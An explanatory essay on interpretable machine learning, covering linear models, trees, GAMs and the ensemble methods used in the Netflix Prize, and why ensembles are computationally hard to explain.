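# Why ensembles and matrix factorizations are hard to interpret, and what interpretability costs in predictive accuracy

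## What it means to read a predictive model

A predictive model is a function that turns the known features of a new case into a prediction. A bank might use a loan applicant's income and debts to predict the chance of default, and a hospital might use a patient's test results to predict the chance of death within a month. A computer builds the function from past cases, but the people who use it often also want to follow how it gets from features to prediction, to check it for mistakes and sometimes to learn why borrowers default or patients die. Whatever makes that possible is usually called interpretability. Researchers disagree about what it consists of and how much it reduces predictive accuracy.

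### Fitting, and why test error is the yardstick

*Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2025) describes fitting as selection. The analyst starts with a set of candidate rules, and an algorithm picks the one that does best on past cases with known outcomes. One example uses a student's average homework grade to predict whether they will pass the final exam. The candidate rules are the possible cut-off grades, and the past cases are last year's students.

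"Does best" needs a number, so the analyst chooses a loss function, which puts a cost on each kind of mistake. For yes-or-no outcomes the common choice is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one; for quantities it is often the squared difference between prediction and outcome. Some mistakes are far dearer than others. For a fire alarm, Seldin sets a lost house at 3,000,000 Danish kroner against 2,000 for calling out the fire brigade for nothing. If h is the model, ℓ the loss and (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) the past cases, then the training error is the average loss on those cases:

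(1/n) Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

What the bank cares about is the expected loss on the next applicant, E[ℓ(h(X), Y)], which nobody can observe directly.

The training error is a poor estimate of the error on new cases, because the algorithm chose h for its fit to the training cases. For example, the nearest-neighbour rule predicts the outcome of the most similar past case. Each past case is its own nearest neighbour, so the training error is zero however badly the rule predicts new cases. Seldin compares the problem to picking an archer for a competition after a single trial shot each. With enough poor archers, one of them will probably hit the bullseye by luck and be picked. A model overfits when it matches accidents of the past cases that new cases do not repeat.

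The remedy is to hold some cases back. Test error is a model's average error on cases that played no part in fitting it, and Seldin counts choosing between models as part of fitting. Suppose an analyst dislikes the test result of one method, tries a neural network instead, and keeps the network because it does better on the same test cases. Those cases have now helped to choose the model, so they are no longer a true test set, and the network's score on them makes it look more accurate than it is.

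Machine learning researchers routinely break the rule against reusing test data by publishing test sets and competing on them for years. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that this worked better than statistical theory gave reason to expect. On image data, the ranking of models on one test set largely held on others, although their accuracy figures did not. If the same is true of loan or patient records, a benchmark is a better guide to whether a black box beats a readable model than to by how much. Test error also becomes a less reliable guide if next year's applicants differ from last year's, as they might in a recession.

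### Three small models of default

ISLP's *Credit Card Default Data* is a simulated teaching data set that records the balance, income and student status of 10,000 card customers, and whether each one defaulted. It is small enough to illustrate three kinds of model.

A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. For a yes-or-no outcome the usual version is logistic regression, in which the sum gives the logarithm of the odds. On the 10,000 customers the fitting procedure returns roughly this:

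log-odds of default = −10.87 + 0.00574 × balance + 0.000003 × income − 0.65 (if a student)

A non-student with a balance of $1,500 and an income of $40,000 gets −10.87 + 8.61 + 0.12 = −2.14, which converts to a probability of about 10%. At a balance of $2,000, the probability is about 67%. Income has little effect on the result, and its weight is too small to tell apart from zero.

A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions. A hypothetical tree for the same customers might first split them by whether their balance exceeds $1,800. It would predict repayment for those at or below that amount and split the rest by income. Each end point shows the share of past customers there who defaulted. The standard algorithm tries many features and cut-offs, keeps the split that best separates defaulters from the rest, then repeats the search within each group. It never revisits an earlier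 split. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, cite this greedy approach as one reason trees can be larger than necessary.

The generalized additive model (GAM) keeps the adding-up of a linear model and drops the straight lines. Hastie and Tibshirani (1986), in *Generalized Additive Models*, replaced each product of weight and feature with a smooth curve:

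g(E[Y]) = s₀ + s₁(x₁) + s₂(x₂) + … + sₚ(xₚ)

Here g is a link function, which is again the log-odds when predicting default. The curve for balance could stay flat up to $1,000 and then climb steeply, while the curve for income could fall and level off. The procedure draws each curve by fitting a short line through a window of neighbouring cases around each point. If the analyst picks the window width that best fits the data in hand, the window shrinks to a single case and the curve runs through every observation, which is overfitting again. Hastie and Tibshirani instead leave out one case at a time and pick the width that best predicts the omitted cases.

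Adding 1 to the balance curve and subtracting 1 from the income curve leaves every prediction unchanged. The data therefore don't determine the height of either curve, so statisticians centre each one on zero by convention.

A GAM is easy to read because one plot per feature shows the whole model. *DNAMite* (2024), a paper on predicting survival times, defines a "glass-box" model as one that a collection of simple plots describes completely. In a GAM, however, the effect of balance cannot depend on income unless the analyst adds a term for that pair. Pair terms can also be plotted, but 500 features have 124,750 pairs.

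### Three senses of "interpretable"

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that papers kept calling models interpretable without defining the term, and distinguished three things people seemed to mean by it.

*Simulatability*, the strictest, requires that a person can take the inputs and parameters and work through every step to the prediction in reasonable time. The default formula above meets this requirement. A linear model with 500 features does not, because one prediction takes over forty minutes at five seconds per term, and nobody can hold the whole sum in mind. A tree twenty questions deep can have more than a million end points, so nobody can take in the whole tree, although anyone can trace the prediction for a single customer through at most twenty questions. Billa and colleagues wanted trees that a person could take in whole, so they allowed at most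 six levels.

*Decomposability* requires each input, parameter and calculation to have its own intuitive explanation. The 500-feature model can pass if its features have plain meanings, because each weight is the strength of association between one named feature and the outcome. GAMs pass too. A linear model with five anonymous or heavily engineered features fails because a person couldn't explain any part of it, even if they could calculate its output in under a minute.

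*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the fitting procedure. Fitting a linear model by least squares provably converges, and under ordinary conditions it reaches a single solution. Lipton saw no comparable guarantee for deep neural networks. Billa and colleagues count nearest-neighbour methods as algorithmically transparent because the rule that produces a prediction is fully known. Applying that rule by hand to the card data would still require calculating 10,000 distances for each new customer.

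Lipton concludes that linear models are not strictly more interpretable than deep networks, and that a compact network can be more transparent than an unwieldy list of rules. This seems right as an argument against labelling whole families of models as interpretable or not, but it is a weaker argument against calling a particular model interpretable. For example, the default formula, with its three weights, passes all three tests.

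### Reading a model against a specification

Passing all three is still not enough for many purposes. The default model gives being a student a weight of +0.40 when student status is the only feature, but −0.65 when balance and income are included. In the first model, students' odds of default are about 50% higher than non-students'; in the second, they are about half those of non-students with the same balance and income. Both weights are calculated correctly, but students in these data carry larger balances, and once the model includes balance, the student weight covers only the remaining difference. Similarly, Lipton notes that the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the features include old age, infancy and immune deficiency. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2025) treats such correlated features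 as unavoidable in most practical work.

Deciding whether being a student makes default more likely requires a specification, a prior statement of which quantities produce the outcome and how. For example, student life might lead people to run up larger balances, and larger balances might lead to default. Under that specification, the +0.40 weight describes the overall difference between students and others, and the −0.65 weight describes the difference that remains after taking balance and income into account. Test error cannot replace the specification. It will favour the model with more useful features, but lower error does not make that model's student weight the effect of being a student.

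Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) give a philosophical version of the same demand in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*. They call a model elementwise representational if every variable, relation and parameter in it stands for something in the phenomenon. Their standard example is Newton's account of two bodies attracting each other, in which the masses, the distance and the force all have counterparts outside the equation. Scientists usually build such models deliberately, with few variables and a theory behind each.

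Their worked example uses records from Portuguese schools. An imaginary researcher, Laura, predicts mathematics grades (on a scale of 0 to 20) from Portuguese grades and gets the formula 10.46 + 0.77 × (Portuguese grade − average Portuguese grade). The 10.46 is the predicted mathematics grade of a student with an average Portuguese grade. The 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.91, is the strength of the association. Laura then fits a three-layer neural network, and the squared error on test cases falls from 16.0 to 8.9. The network's weights can't be interpreted in the same way, because a high value for one of them can raise the predicted grade, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on all the others.

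We can't tell how much of the drop from 16.0 to 8.9 is due to using a more readable model, because the network had all the available features and the linear model had only one. A fair comparison would give both the same features. The 0.77 is meaningful only if the relation is close to a straight line, as Laura assumed. Even then, it is an association and doesn't show that better Portuguese produces better mathematics.

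A model can therefore be decomposable without meeting the stricter demand. Decomposability requires only that the curve show what the GAM adds for balance, and the plot shows this exactly. Reading the curve against a specification means taking it as the effect of balance on borrowers, and that interpretation can be false even when the plot is entirely correct.

### Readable by design, or explained afterwards

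There are two ways to produce something a person can read. One is to restrict the model's form before fitting, so that it comes out as a short tree, a sparse sum or a set of curves. The other is to fit whatever model predicts best and explain it afterward, which researchers call post-hoc explanation. The explanation is often a surrogate, a simple model fitted to imitate the complex model's predictions.

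Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that the second route cannot fully succeed. A surrogate that matched the black box everywhere would make the black box unnecessary. If it matches on only 90% of cases, it is wrong on the other 10%, and the user does not know which cases those are. Even a surrogate that agrees almost perfectly can mislead. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a score based only on age and criminal history could produce the same pattern.

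The argument is strong against surrogates but weaker against explanations that don't try to replace the model and only answer one question about it, such as how its average prediction changes as balance rises. Such an answer can be exact and still leave most of the model undescribed. Freiesleben and colleagues build on this by using the model as a whole to answer questions about the phenomenon, and they give up on interpreting the parts of a network. Lipton also sees a practical advantage in explaining a model after fitting, because this does not reduce its accuracy, but warns that an explanation tuned to satisfy its audience may be plausible but false.

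Whichever route an analyst takes, two questions remain. The first is what prevents the analyst from checking a model's parts against a specification when the model averages many smaller models, as ensembles do, or compresses a table into a few numerical components, as singular value decomposition (SVD) does. The second is whether removing that obstacle raises test error. Mumuni and Mumuni say it tends to, while Rudin calls this a myth.

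## How combining models lowers error

An ensemble combines the predictions of several models, called base models, into one prediction by averaging, adding or voting. Ensembles take longer to fit than a single model and have more parts to check, but people use them because their test error is usually lower than that of their base models. The standard methods differ in how they produce the base models and how they combine the predictions.

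### Bagging and random forests

A decision tree fitted to the 10,000 card customers is unstable because the greedy fitting procedure makes every later split depend on the first. With slightly different customers, the first cut-off might fall at a balance of $1,700 instead of $1,800, and every split below it could change.

Bagging, which the statistician Leo Breiman introduced in 1996, averages over this instability. The analyst draws 10,000 customers at random from the 10,000, putting each one back before the next draw, so some customers appear several times and about 37% don't appear at all. The analyst fits a tree to that sample, repeats the procedure a few hundred times, and averages the trees' predicted probabilities of default. For any one customer, more than a third of the trees were trained without that customer, so the error of those trees' average prediction is a fair check on the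 ensemble. *Combining Predictions for an accurate Recommender System* (Jahrer, Töscher and Legenstein, 2010) uses this "out-of-bag" error to choose a model's settings.

Bagged trees tend to resemble one another. If balance is by far the best predictor of default, nearly every tree will split on it first. Random forests, which Breiman proposed in 2001, modify bagging by choosing each split from only a few features, drawn at random. Jahrer and colleagues suggest the square root of the number of features as a starting point, so ten features out of 100. Many trees then split first on a feature other than balance. Each tree is usually a little worse as a result, but the trees are less alike, and their average prediction often improves.

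### Boosting and stacking

Unlike bagging, which fits its trees independently, boosting fits each tree to the errors left by the trees before it. Suppose a hospital wants to predict how many days patients will stay. Gradient boosting, which Jerome Friedman introduced in 1999, can start by predicting the average stay, say 6 days, for everyone. For a patient who stayed 10 days, the remaining error is 4 days. The procedure fits a small tree to all the patients' errors, and this tree might put the patient in a group whose average error is 3 days. It then adds only a fraction of that correction, often a tenth, which raises the prediction to 6.3 days. The next tree fits the new errors, including the 3.7 days left for this patient, and the process repeats for hundreds of trees. Since the training error can keep falling long after the model has begun to overfit, the analyst stops adding trees when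 the error on held-back cases no longer improves.

Each later tree predicts the error left by the trees before it, not the length of a stay, so it can't be interpreted on its own.

The methods can be nested. Töscher, Jahrer and Bell (2009), in *The BigChaos Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize*, describe a model made of 32 boosting chains, each fitted to its own bagged sample, with random features at every split. At their recommended settings, each chain has 250 trees, for a total of 8,000.

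Stacking, also known as blending, combines models of different kinds and uses data to decide how much weight each one gets. David Wolpert described it in 1992. The analyst holds back some cases, fits a linear model, a forest and a neural network to the rest, and records what each predicts for the held-back cases. The analyst then trains another model, often a plain linear regression, to predict the true outcomes from those predictions. Without held-back cases, the regression would give all the weight to a model that has zero error on its own training data, such as a nearest-neighbour rule. After setting the weights, the analyst can refit the base models on all the data.

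### The ambiguity decomposition

In *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, Krogh and Vedelsby (1994) derived an exact expression for how much averaging models' predictions lowers error. The algebra holds for any models that predict a quantity, not only neural networks.

Let y be the true outcome, f₁, …, f_B the predictions of B models for one case, and f̄ the average of those predictions. Each model's error splits into its distance from the average and the average's distance from the truth:

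fᵢ − y = (fᵢ − f̄) + (f̄ − y)

Squaring both sides and averaging over the models gives

(1/B) Σ (fᵢ − y)² = (1/B) Σ (fᵢ − f̄)² + (f̄ − y)² + 2(f̄ − y) × (1/B) Σ (fᵢ − f̄)

The last term is zero, because deviations from an average always sum to zero. Rearranging the rest gives

(f̄ − y)² = (1/B) Σ (fᵢ − y)² − (1/B) Σ (fᵢ − f̄)²

The squared error of an ensemble's average prediction equals the average squared error of its members minus the average squared difference between their predictions and that average. Krogh and Vedelsby call the subtracted term the ensemble's ambiguity. This also holds for weighted averages, as long as the weights sum to one.

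Suppose three models predict that a patient will stay 7, 12 and 14 days, and the patient stays 10. The models' squared errors are 9, 4 and 16, which average 9.67. The mean prediction is 11, and the three predictions' squared distances from it are 16, 1 and 9, which average 8.67. The squared error of the mean prediction is the difference, 9.67 − 8.67 = 1, which matches its error of one day.

So for squared error, the gain over the average member is exactly the members' disagreement. Three identical models would gain nothing. This matters for interpretation because averaging helps only when the members give conflicting accounts of the data. For this patient, at least two of the three predictions must be wrong, and no member predicts the ensemble's 11 days. The conflict can be mild, as it is between two linear models with slightly different weights, but then averaging gains little.

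The guarantee is relative to the ensemble's average member, so the best member can still be more accurate than the ensemble. If the three models had predicted 10, 14 and 15 days, the first would have been exactly right, while the mean of 13 would have had a squared error of 9. Averaging is still attractive when the analyst can't tell in advance which model will be best for which patient.

Increasing disagreement among models does not always lower the ensemble's error, because whatever makes the models disagree may also make each one less accurate. Krogh and Vedelsby tested this by fitting five small networks to 200 examples of a square wave. When they withheld a different 40 examples from each network, the ensemble's error was the same as when every network had all 200. The extra disagreement had only offset the networks' lost accuracy. In other set-ups the error sometimes rose and sometimes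 fell, and they concluded that it was unclear when withholding data would help. Later researchers built disagreement into the fitting itself, with methods such as *negative correlation learning*. *The Use of the Ambiguity Decomposition in Neural Network Ensemble Learning Methods* shows that this method exploits this same formula.

An analyst can calculate the spread before knowing the outcome, because its formula does not include y. In the hospital example, the spread is 8.67, so the members' average squared error must be at least 8.67, however long the patient stays. A small spread does not guarantee a small error, because all the models may be making the same mistake.

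*Combining Predictors* shows that only one family of error measures splits up in this way. Even the weaker guarantee fails when error is measured by counting wrong yes-or-no predictions. If three models are each right 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is right 64.8% of the time. But if each is right only 40% of the time, the vote is right 35.2% of the time, which is worse than any single model.

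### How many models, and how different

The decomposition describes a given set of models. A second formula describes what to expect from adding more of them. Suppose that, if the analyst could collect the training data afresh many times, each model's prediction for a given patient would vary with variance s², and that any two models' predictions would have correlation r. The variance of the average of B models comes from B variances of s² and B(B − 1) covariances of rs², all divided by B²:

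Var(f̄) = (1/B²) [B s² + B(B − 1) r s²] = r s² + (1 − r) s²/B

Only the second term shrinks as B grows. With s² = 16 and r = 0.5, the variance is 16 for one model, 8.8 for ten and 8.08 for a hundred, and it stays above 8 however many models are added.

Lowering the correlation reduces the variance much more. If r falls to 0.2, the average of a hundred models has a variance of about 3.3. Random forests apply this reasoning by restricting the features available at each split, which makes the trees less similar but can make each one more erratic. If the restriction lowers r from 0.5 to 0.2 but raises s² from 16 to 20, the variance of a hundred-tree average is about 4.2, roughly half the 8.08 it would be without the restriction.

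Neither term covers an error that all the models share. If every tree underestimates the stays of elderly patients by two days, so does their average. Different kinds of model are less likely to make the same error, which is one reason to combine them. Boosting trains each new model to reduce the errors that remain, so it can correct a shared error that averaging similar trees would leave in place.

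### The Netflix Prize

The best-known demonstration that combining models lowers error was a contest run by Netflix, which then rented out DVDs by post. In October 2006 it offered $1 million to the first team to cut the error of Cinematch, its system for predicting film ratings, by 10%. *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (Feuerverger, He and Khatri, 2012) reports that the data contained 100,480,507 ratings of one to five stars, given by 480,189 customers to 17,770 films. Almost 99% of the possible pairs of customer and film had no rating. Netflix scored entries by root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual stars.

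Netflix withheld the ratings of a further 2.8 million pairs and split them into two halves without revealing which pair was in which. A public leaderboard showed each team's error on one half, the quiz set. The other half, the test set, decided the prize, and Netflix kept the results on it secret to protect it from reuse. Contestants also had a probe set of 1.4 million known ratings with similar properties, which they could hold back for their own checks. Errors on the three sets differ by amounts that are large by the standards of the contest, so they are not interchangeable.

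| Predictor | RMSE, quiz set | RMSE, test set |
|---|---|---|
| Each film's average rating | 1.0540 | – |
| Cinematch | 0.9514 | 0.9525 |
| BigChaos's most accurate single factorization | 0.8788 | – |
| Progress Prize winner, 2007 | 0.8712 | 0.8723 |
| Progress Prize winner, 2008 | 0.8616 | 0.8627 |
| Grand Prize target | 0.8563 | 0.8572 |
| Grand Prize winner, 2009 | 0.8554 | 0.8567 |

The figures come from Feuerverger and colleagues, except those for the single factorization and the quiz target, which come from the report by Töscher and colleagues. BigChaos was one of the three teams that merged to win.

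The most successful single method was matrix factorization, a relative of singular value decomposition that describes each customer and each film by a short list of numbers and predicts a rating by multiplying the two lists together. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, thought that some of the film numbers had a recognisable meaning. BigChaos's most accurate factorization, a very complicated one that also tracked changes in taste over time, had an error 7.6% below Cinematch's on the quiz set. This single model achieved about three quarters of the winning improvement.

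Blending accounted for the rest of the reduction in error. Jahrer and colleagues measured its effect using 18 models from the contest. The best single model had an error of 0.8871 on the probe set. They fitted a linear blend to a random half of the probe set and tested it on the other half, where its error was 0.8753. Their most elaborate combination, which bagged and blended several kinds of blending model, had an error of 0.8730 on the same half. Going from the best single model to the linear blend therefore reduced error about five times as much as going from the linear blend to the most elaborate combination.

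The weights in the linear blend don't reliably show how accurate each model was, because each weight depends on what the other 17 models already supply. The third most accurate model, a nearest-neighbour method, had the most negative weight, −0.094, while the tenth most accurate had the third largest positive weight. Because some weights are negative, the blend is not an average in Krogh and Vedelsby's sense, so their formula applies to it only as a guide.

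*Big & Personal* (Amatriain, 2013), an account from inside Netflix, reports errors of 0.8914 for a matrix factorization, 0.8990 for a restricted Boltzmann machine (a type of neural network) and 0.88 for a linear blend of the two, but doesn't name the data set. The squared errors of the two models average 0.801, and the squared error of the blend is 0.774. If the blend was close to a plain average, the difference of 0.027 is the spread of the models' predictions, which means that they typically differed by about a third of a star. *Netflix Prize*, a teaching note from the University of Edinburgh, makes the same point, explaining that the Boltzmann machines did not beat well-tuned factorizations but made different mistakes, so averaging the two helped.

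### The winning blend

The team BellKor won the 2007 Progress Prize, an annual award for the best result so far, with a blend of 107 sets of predictions. According to the team's report, quoted in the blog post *bellkor algorithm overview* (2008), far fewer would have been enough. Three sets gave an error of 0.8793, about 7.6% below Cinematch's if that figure is for the quiz set. Eleven gave an 8% improvement, and all 107 gave 8.43%. The team advised others to put most of their effort into developing substantially different approaches rather than refining one.

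Progress then slowed. Caltech's *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks* reports an improvement of more than 8.5% in the first 18 months, but the remaining 1.5 percentage points took about 16 months more. Teams found that they could improve fastest by merging with rivals whose models differed from their own. Bell, Bennett and colleagues (2009) recall in *The Million Dollar Programming Prize* that the teams in fifth and sixth place jumped to second by merging. The 2008 Progress Prize went to a linear blend of results from BellKor and BigChaos, as Töscher and Jahrer (2008) describe in *The BigChaos Solution to the Netflix Prize 2008*.

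Until autumn 2008, BigChaos tuned each model to be as accurate as possible and blended them afterwards. The team then began tuning each new model for what it added to the blend of all the earlier ones. For many models this meant fitting them past the point where their own error was lowest, which made the individual models worse but improved the ensemble. One nearest-neighbour model on the team's final list has a quiz error of 1.1148, which is worse than predicting each film's average rating. Krogh and Vedelsby's analysis of the best weights explains why such a model can still be worth including. A member's contribution depends on its squared error minus its squared distance from the ensemble, so an inaccurate model can help if its predictions are far enough from the ensemble's.

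The final entry was a linear blend of 820 sets of predictions, many of them already blends. Töscher and colleagues found that 18 of the sets were enough to reach the 10% target on the quiz set, but those 18 drew on many more models. Eleven were nonlinear blends, and the first on the list combined 1,149 small neural networks, each of which took three randomly chosen predictors as input from a pool of several hundred.

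The team fitted the final weights to the quiz set, although it had never seen a quiz rating. Linear regression needs the sum of the products of each model's predictions x and the true ratings y, and

Σxy = ½ [Σy² + Σx² − Σ(y − x)²]

The team knew its own predictions, could calculate Σy² from the known variance of the quiz ratings, and could get the last sum from the leaderboard error. This in effect turned the quiz set into training data. Töscher and colleagues estimated that an ordinary regression with 800 predictors would make the quiz error about 0.0007 lower than the test error, nearly the whole margin by which they beat the quiz target. They reduced this risk by shrinking the weights towards zero. The winning entry's error was 0.0013 higher on the test set than on the quiz set. Cinematch's was 0.0011 higher, so most of the gap probably reflects slightly harder test ratings rather than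 overfitting.

The winning entry, submitted on July 26, 2009, had a test error 10.06% lower than Cinematch's. Twenty minutes later a rival coalition called The Ensemble submitted a blend with the same test error to four decimal places, and lost because it was later. Feuerverger and colleagues think 10% was close to the best anyone could do with these data, since people do not rate films consistently. That would help explain why the last fraction of a percent took hundreds of models.

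Netflix never deployed the winning blend. After the first Progress Prize, it took the two strongest of the 107 methods, matrix factorization and the restricted Boltzmann machine, and adapted them to handle more than 5 billion ratings and to update as customers added new ones. Both were still in use in 2013. Amatriain writes that Netflix also evaluated some of the new methods in the final solution, but the extra accuracy did not seem to justify the engineering work. By then the company was moving from DVDs to streaming, where it could see what people watched and cared less about predicting their star ratings. Amatriain does not mention interpretability as a reason, and the two models Netflix kept were also hard to interpret.

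## Why a combined model is harder to read than its parts

Averaging models lowers error only to the extent that they disagree, so an accurate ensemble usually contains many models that make different predictions for the same cases. Each model may be short enough to read in seconds, but reading them all together is much harder, even when each one is as simple as possible.

### Eleven one-question trees

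Suppose a lender records eleven yes-or-no warning signs for each customer, such as a missed payment in the past year. Each of eleven decision trees checks a different sign and votes "risky" if the customer shows it. The combined model labels a customer risky if at least six trees vote that way. Each tree has two end points, so the combined model has 22.

A single tree that gives every customer the same answer as the ensemble needs at least 924 end points. A customer with exactly six signs gets a yes, but would get a no if any one of the six were missing, so that customer's path through the tree must check all six. Two customers with different sets of six signs can't share an end point, because the path to it would require more than six signs and neither customer has that many. There are 462 ways to choose six signs from eleven, so the tree needs at least 462 end points for yes. The same argument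 for customers who lack exactly six signs gives at least 462 for no. A tree that checks the signs in a fixed order and stops once it has found six present or six absent has exactly 924 end points. With 21 signs, the minimum is 352,716 for each answer.

Explanations of single decisions multiply in the same way. If a customer shows all eleven signs, any six of them are enough to settle the decision. The lender could therefore give any of 462 true and equally short explanations, and the model provides no basis for choosing among them.

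How hard a model is to read depends partly on the kind of description we allow. The ensemble can also be described in one line, as counting the signs and answering yes at six or more. The single tree is huge because its branches can't rejoin, even when they have reached the same count. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) analyses decision diagrams, which are like trees except that branches may merge. A diagram for the eleven signs needs 36 questions, one for each combination of up to five yeses and up to five noes so far, while the tree needs 923.

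Most ensembles can't be described as briefly as "count the signs". Suppose the eleven votes have weights of 9, 7, 6, 5, 4, 4, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1, and a yes requires more than half of the total of 44. The four heaviest signs are then enough for a yes, but the seven lightest are not. The rule is still a weighted sum, but "any six" no longer describes which sets of signs are enough. If each tree can also test several signs, one might vote yes for a missed payment only if the customer is new, and another only if the customer is not. A sign then has no fixed weight, because its effect on the vote depends on the other signs. In general, the only complete description of such an ensemble is the list of its trees.

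### Explanations as questions for a computer

Even if nobody can take in the whole ensemble, a computer might still answer particular questions about it. Barceló and colleagues proposed comparing models by how hard such questions are to answer. In their example, a journal uses a model to accept or reject papers, and a rejected author demands an explanation. The editor could name the smallest change that would have led to acceptance, such as a better motivation and two fewer formulas. The editor could instead say that the paper had more than ten pages in a font smaller than 11 points, which meant rejection whatever else it contained. Or the editor could say that the journal accepts only one in twenty papers that don't cite it.

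They call one class of models strictly more *computationally interpretable* than another, for a given question, if that question belongs to a strictly easier complexity class for the first. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, use this definition to compare ensembles with their base models. For a model f and a case x, they ask five questions:

- Is a given set of features a *sufficient reason*? It is if fixing those features at their values in x guarantees the prediction f(x), whatever values the other features take.
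- What is the smallest sufficient reason?
- What is the smallest set of features whose values someone could change to alter the prediction?
- If some features keep their values and the others vary freely, in what share of the combinations does the prediction stay the same?
- What is each feature's Shapley value?

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a team's winnings among its members. Here the features are the team and the prediction is what they divide. Let v(S) be the model's expected prediction when the features in S have their values from x and the others vary at random. With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

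φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. In other words, reveal the features one at a time, note how much the expected prediction changes when feature i appears, and average that change over all possible orders.

For example, suppose a tree answers 1 only if a customer is new and has missed a payment. Half of customers are new, a fifth have missed a payment, and the two are independent. The expected prediction is 0.1 before we know anything about the customer. For a customer with both features, learning first that the customer is new raises it to 0.2, and learning first about the missed payment raises it to 0.5. Learning the other feature then raises it to 1. "New" therefore adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, and its Shapley value is the average, 0.3. The missed payment adds 0.4 or 0.8,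 so its Shapley value is 0.6. The two values sum to 0.9, the difference between the expected prediction of 0.1 and the final prediction of 1.

Calculating exact Shapley values for a model with two features takes four expected predictions. With 50 features, applying the formula directly requires about 560 trillion sets of features for each feature, so exact calculation is practical only if the model's structure allows a shortcut.

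### Single models and ensembles compared

Bassan and colleagues report the following complexity classes. "Linear" means a linear classifier, which outputs yes when a weighted sum reaches a threshold. The ensembles decide by majority or weighted vote.

| Question | One tree | Many trees | One linear model | Many linear models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check a sufficient reason | P | coNP-complete | P | coNP-complete |
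| Smallest change | P | NP-complete | P | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Σ₂-complete | P | Σ₂-complete |
| Share of combinations | P | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |
| Shapley values | P | #P-hard | #P-complete | #P-hard |

P contains the questions a computer can answer in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. A question is "hard" for a class if it is at least as difficult as anything in the class, and "complete" if it also belongs to the class. For an NP-complete question, a computer can quickly check a proposed answer, but no known method quickly finds one in every case. If someone claims that changing three features would alter the prediction and says how, a computer only has to make the changes and see whether the prediction changes. For a coNP-complete question, one counterexample refutes a claim, but confirming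 the claim may mean ruling out every possible counterexample. For a Σ₂-complete question, the computer must search for a set, and even checking a candidate is coNP-complete. #P is the class of counting problems, which complexity theorists believe to be harder still. The gaps between the classes rest on standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP.

Going from one tree to many makes all five questions harder. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) also notes that one of them, finding the shortest sufficient reason, is already hard for a single tree. The tests along a customer's path always form a sufficient reason, but a shorter one may exist because other branches can lead to the same answer.

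This question is easier to answer for a single linear model because a computer can rank the features by weight. In the weighted example above, a customer with all eleven signs scores 44. Removing the signs with weights of 9, 7 and 6 lowers the score to 22, which is no longer more than half, and removing fewer signs would not be enough. It is harder to count exactly how many combinations pass the threshold. When the weights are unequal and have many digits, every known method comes close to trying all the combinations. When the weights are small whole numbers, the computer can count by building up the possible totals one feature at a time. Bassan and colleagues show that with such weights, both counting and computing Shapley values become easy for one linear model but stay hard for large ensembles of linear models.

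The proof for ensembles shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose a lender has a list of ten risky combinations, each made up of three conditions. Ten trees each check one combination, and nine more trees always vote yes. If a customer matches at least one combination, at least ten of the nineteen trees vote yes. Otherwise only nine do, so the majority vote is yes only for customers who match something on the list. Checking whether the ensemble's output is always yes therefore means checking whether the list covers every possible customer, which is a classic coNP-complete problem for lists of arbitrary length.

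None of these trees uses more than three tests, so shrinking the base models does not help. Bassan and colleagues prove that each of the five questions stays hard for ensembles of trees, linear models or neural networks, even when the size of every base model has a fixed upper limit.

They find that a single neural network is already about as hard to interpret as an ensemble of networks, because the ensemble can be merged into one network not much larger than its parts combined. The original networks sit side by side, and an added final layer takes their vote. Trees can't be merged this way, as the eleven warning signs showed.

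### Two linear models, or a few trees

Linear models become computationally hard to interpret once two are combined. Suppose five yes-or-no features have weights of 5, 8, 12, 17 and 21. One model votes yes if the total weight of the features present in a case is below 30, and the other votes yes if it is above 30. A tie counts as yes, so the ensemble predicts no only when the total is exactly 30. Only one of the 32 possible combinations, 5 + 8 + 17, gives that total. If both thresholds move to 31, no combination matches it, and the ensemble predicts yes for every case.

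Finding out whether the answer can ever be no means working out whether any subset of the weights adds up to the target. This is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete, and 60 features have more than 10¹⁸ subsets. Two linear models are enough to make it hard to check a sufficient reason or find the smallest change, and five are enough to put finding the smallest sufficient reason in its hardest complexity class. The other two questions are already hard for a single linear model.

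The result depends on the weights having many digits, because subset-sum is difficult only in that case. If an analyst rounds the weights to small whole numbers, a computer can easily solve the two-model problem by tabulating the reachable totals. The result also depends on combining the models by vote. If the ensemble added the two models' scores before applying a threshold, the weights would cancel and leave a constant. More generally, the sum or average of any number of linear scores is another linear score, with one weight per feature.

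A tree with 100 end points sorts every case into one of 100 groups, and three such trees sort cases into at most a million combinations of groups. A computer can discard the impossible combinations, such as those that require a balance both above $1,800 and below $1,000, and work out the vote for the rest. A linear model with n yes-or-no features has no comparably short list of groups, because it can produce up to 2ⁿ different totals.

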